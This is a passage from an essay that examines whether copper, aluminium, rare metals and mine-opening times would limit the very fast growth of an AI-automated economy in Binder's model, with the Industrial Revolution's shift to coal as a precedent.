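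Recycling would hardly help. If use grows by 3% a year and equipment lasts twenty years, scrap can supply up to 55% of current use. If use grew at a rate of 0.59 a year, equipment scrapped after only five years would supply 5%, because so little equipment existed five years earlier. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in buildings, cables and machines. Recovering every tonne would extend the reserves by only about a year.

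Starting from today's use may also greatly underestimate copper demand. Binder's rule is that doubling the stock of buildings and machines takes about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. If the whole stock grew at 0.59 a year, it would start by using copper at a rate of about 470 million tonnes a year, twenty times what mines produce. Reserves would last less than a year and a half, and all resources less than three and a half years. But the fast-growing economy needs steelworks and power stations without a matching number of houses, so the truth should lie between the two calculations.

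This also shows a weakness in Binder's cost estimates. He assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the capital a mine needs per tonne of copper. He estimates that this capital would be 1.4 times today's level for an economy twice today's size, 2 times for one five times the size and 3.3 times for one ten times the size. But by his rule, a tenfold stock would take about 7 billion tonnes more copper, and the USGS estimate is only about 5 billion.

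Mining still poorer rock might not help. Below about 0.1% copper, the metal seems to sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming grains that mills can separate, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that his smooth extrapolation probably breaks down near this point. An expansion of that size would therefore have to substitute other materials for much of its copper, which he thinks is possible.

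### Aluminium for copper

Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper at the same thickness but has a third of the density. An aluminium cable therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, and weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which most factories could tolerate. USGS (2025) lists car radiators, refrigeration tube and power cable among the uses where aluminium can replace copper.

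Aluminium smelters already have most of the capacity they would need to replace copper. If aluminium replaced all 23 million tonnes of copper that mines produce each year, smelters would have to make about 11.5 million tonnes more. They made 74 million tonnes in 2025 and had capacity for almost 80 million, according to USGS (2026), so they could make about half of the extra aluminium without building anything. The rest would require new smelters and power stations, because a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. The whole change would use roughly half as much electricity as Britain does in a year. That is manageable at today's scale, and the actual amount would be smaller because much copper is used for purposes other than conducting electricity.

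At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, bauxite, the usual ore of aluminium, would also run out, in between seven and eight years. USGS puts resources at 55 to 75 billion tonnes and considers this sufficient well into the future, which is reasonable at normal growth rates. Once bauxite ran out, producers would need clay and other common rocks, which contain practically unlimited aluminium but cost more to process. Hardly any company uses them today, so a switch to clay would start from a smaller base than the switch from copper to aluminium.

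Some uses of copper would also be hard to switch to aluminium. Chipmakers replaced aluminium wiring with copper in the late 1990s because copper performed better in very fine lines. Robots need small, light motors, and a 30% larger motor in every joint would make the whole robot heavier. Aluminium can still relieve a copper shortage if cables and transformers switch to it, leaving the copper for motors and chips.

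### Could mines open in time?

Critics of fast-growth estimates often point out that mines are slow to open. By the usual estimates, a new mine takes about sixteen years from discovery to first output. Exploration and studies take about twelve of those years, and construction takes fewer than three.

Output could double faster than once every three years even if mines take three years to build. If the number of robots doubled every year, miners could start enough work at once to multiply output eightfold by the time it finished. The building time does tie up capital, for about a year and a half on average by Binder's rule of thumb, because builders spend the money gradually. At a rate of 0.59 a year, this delay makes the mine effectively 2.4 times as expensive. According to the table above, that would barely slow growth in the case of copper.

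Somebody has to start building long before the demand exists. If a mine took three years to open, the economy would by then be nearly six times as large as when the mine was funded. Tilton found that firms in the 1970s delayed even a change of equipment until they were sure that a price rise would last. AI planners might be more willing to build ahead of demand, but their owners would still bear the loss if the expansion stalled. Until the new mines opened, the growing industries would have to take copper from other buyers, such as house builders, which they could probably do for a while because they would start out small.

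Past booms give some idea of how quickly mining can grow. Mines outside the United States produced 6,100 tonnes of lithium in 1994, according to USGS, and world output in 2025 was about 290,000 tonnes, which implies a doubling roughly every five and a half years. Rare earth output rose sixfold over the same period, doubling every twelve years. Neither rate is the fastest possible, because output followed demand. Lithium prices collapsed in 2023 when supply outgrew demand from battery makers. Even so, lithium is one of the most successful mining expansions on record, and Binder's economy would have to expand output of every major metal more than four times as fast.

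Exploration could be a tighter limit than construction. At 0.59 a year, explored reserves would last five or six years at most, and 70% of the remaining resources are in undiscovered deposits. AI could speed up the analysis of geological surveys, and many robots could drill at once. Nobody knows how much this would shorten the twelve years, because some of that time is spent getting permits and waiting for a better price.

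Binder thinks regulation could not hold back an expansion for long, because if one American state banned the robots, companies would build next door. This argument holds for factories, which can go almost anywhere, but a mining company has to dig where the ore is. Chile, Zaire, China and Qatar each had such a large share of some material that war or policy there led to shortages elsewhere. Binder's calculation assumes a self-sufficient economy. If a country had to import its copper or dysprosium, it would grow only as fast as its suppliers allowed, unless it had stockpiled the metal.

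### Metals without good substitutes

Binder accepts that a few metals have much poorer substitutes than copper does. Magnets made of ferrite, a ceramic, store about a tenth as much energy as neodymium magnets of the same size. Dysprosium makes up a small part of rare earth ore, so he proposes mining 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium needed and discarding or storing the rest. That is wasteful but possible, because the ore exists. He estimates that dysprosium mining would need seven times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times today's size.

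Mines produce only 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year. One kind of electrolyser, a machine that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, needs about 400 kilograms of it for each gigawatt of capacity. Even if all the iridium mined went into these machines, it would be enough for at most about 20 gigawatts a year. Alkaline electrolysers also split water and don't need iridium.

Binder can name an existing alternative for most of the metals on his list. Cobalt-free batteries, for instance, are already common. But the list doesn't include helium. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers and have no substitute for it, and an automated economy would need a great many chips.

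Binder's method is also badly suited to finding such problems because it measures inputs in dollars. A metal that costs a few cents per robot has almost no effect on the growth rate in his model, even if its price rises twentyfold. But a robot doesn't work without magnets for its motors, however little they cost. At first the expansion could outbid other users for dysprosium or helium, as jet engine makers did for cobalt. That would no longer be enough once its own demand exceeded world supply, which might take only a few years at Binder's growth rates.

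### Rising prices

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the boom would push up the prices of energy and raw materials throughout the economy while robots reduced people's wages. Binder partly agrees. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the short run as investors outbid each other for machinery and builders.

Poorer ore slows growth because each tonne of metal takes more machines and energy to produce. But a shortage price, like that of cobalt after 1978, mostly transfers money from buyers to mine owners, and if the owners reinvest it, the economy can keep growing at nearly the same rate. Consumers with falling wages would lose because they would have to bid against robot factories for copper and fuel. Shortage prices are therefore more reason to worry about living standards than about growth.

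A high price also draws in miners, recyclers and inventors. But they respond to the price they expect over the life of their investment, and almost all prices would be hard to predict in an economy that doubled every year or two. Investors who expect AI to find a substitute soon have less reason to open a mine now, so the shortage lasts longer if the substitute comes late.

### Did coal free growth from land?

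The most hopeful precedent is the Industrial Revolution. Before it, land limited nearly everything an economy could make, because food, firewood, wool and horse fodder all came from land. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that Britain escaped this limit by replacing land with coal and steam power, and that this substitution could have produced the acceleration in growth without any other improvement in productivity.

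The argument rests on a 2025 paper by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who modelled centuries of British data. After 1750 Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly. If land had been as necessary as before, it would have become scarcer relative to everything else and rents would have risen sharply. They hardly rose, which suggests that the economy had come to depend less on land. The obvious explanation is steam power and coal, which spread at about the same time.

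Imports may also explain part of it, since Britain bought more and more cotton, and later grain, grown on other countries' land, which would have kept rents down at home. The essay is mainly about labour. It suggests that AI could free growth from the limited supply of workers, as coal freed it from land, but notes that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

As a precedent for minerals, coal shows that an economy can outgrow a limit that once seemed absolute, but this took a long time. People had burned coal for heat for centuries, and steam engines were pumping mines from the early 1700s, about a hundred years before growth accelerated. By the usual estimates, British coal output rose about fifteenfold in the nineteenth century, doubling roughly every 25 years, so miners and engineers had decades to sink shafts and build railways. The economy grew by a few per cent a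 year at most, which was explosive only compared with earlier centuries.

The coal that replaced land was also enormously abundant compared with what people used at the time. Aluminium has a similar advantage over copper today, and sunlight has a much larger one over oil. Binder made this case to Fin Moorhouse in the podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), where they discussed why raw-material scarcity "isn't a hard barrier". A reader who reposted the interview thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.
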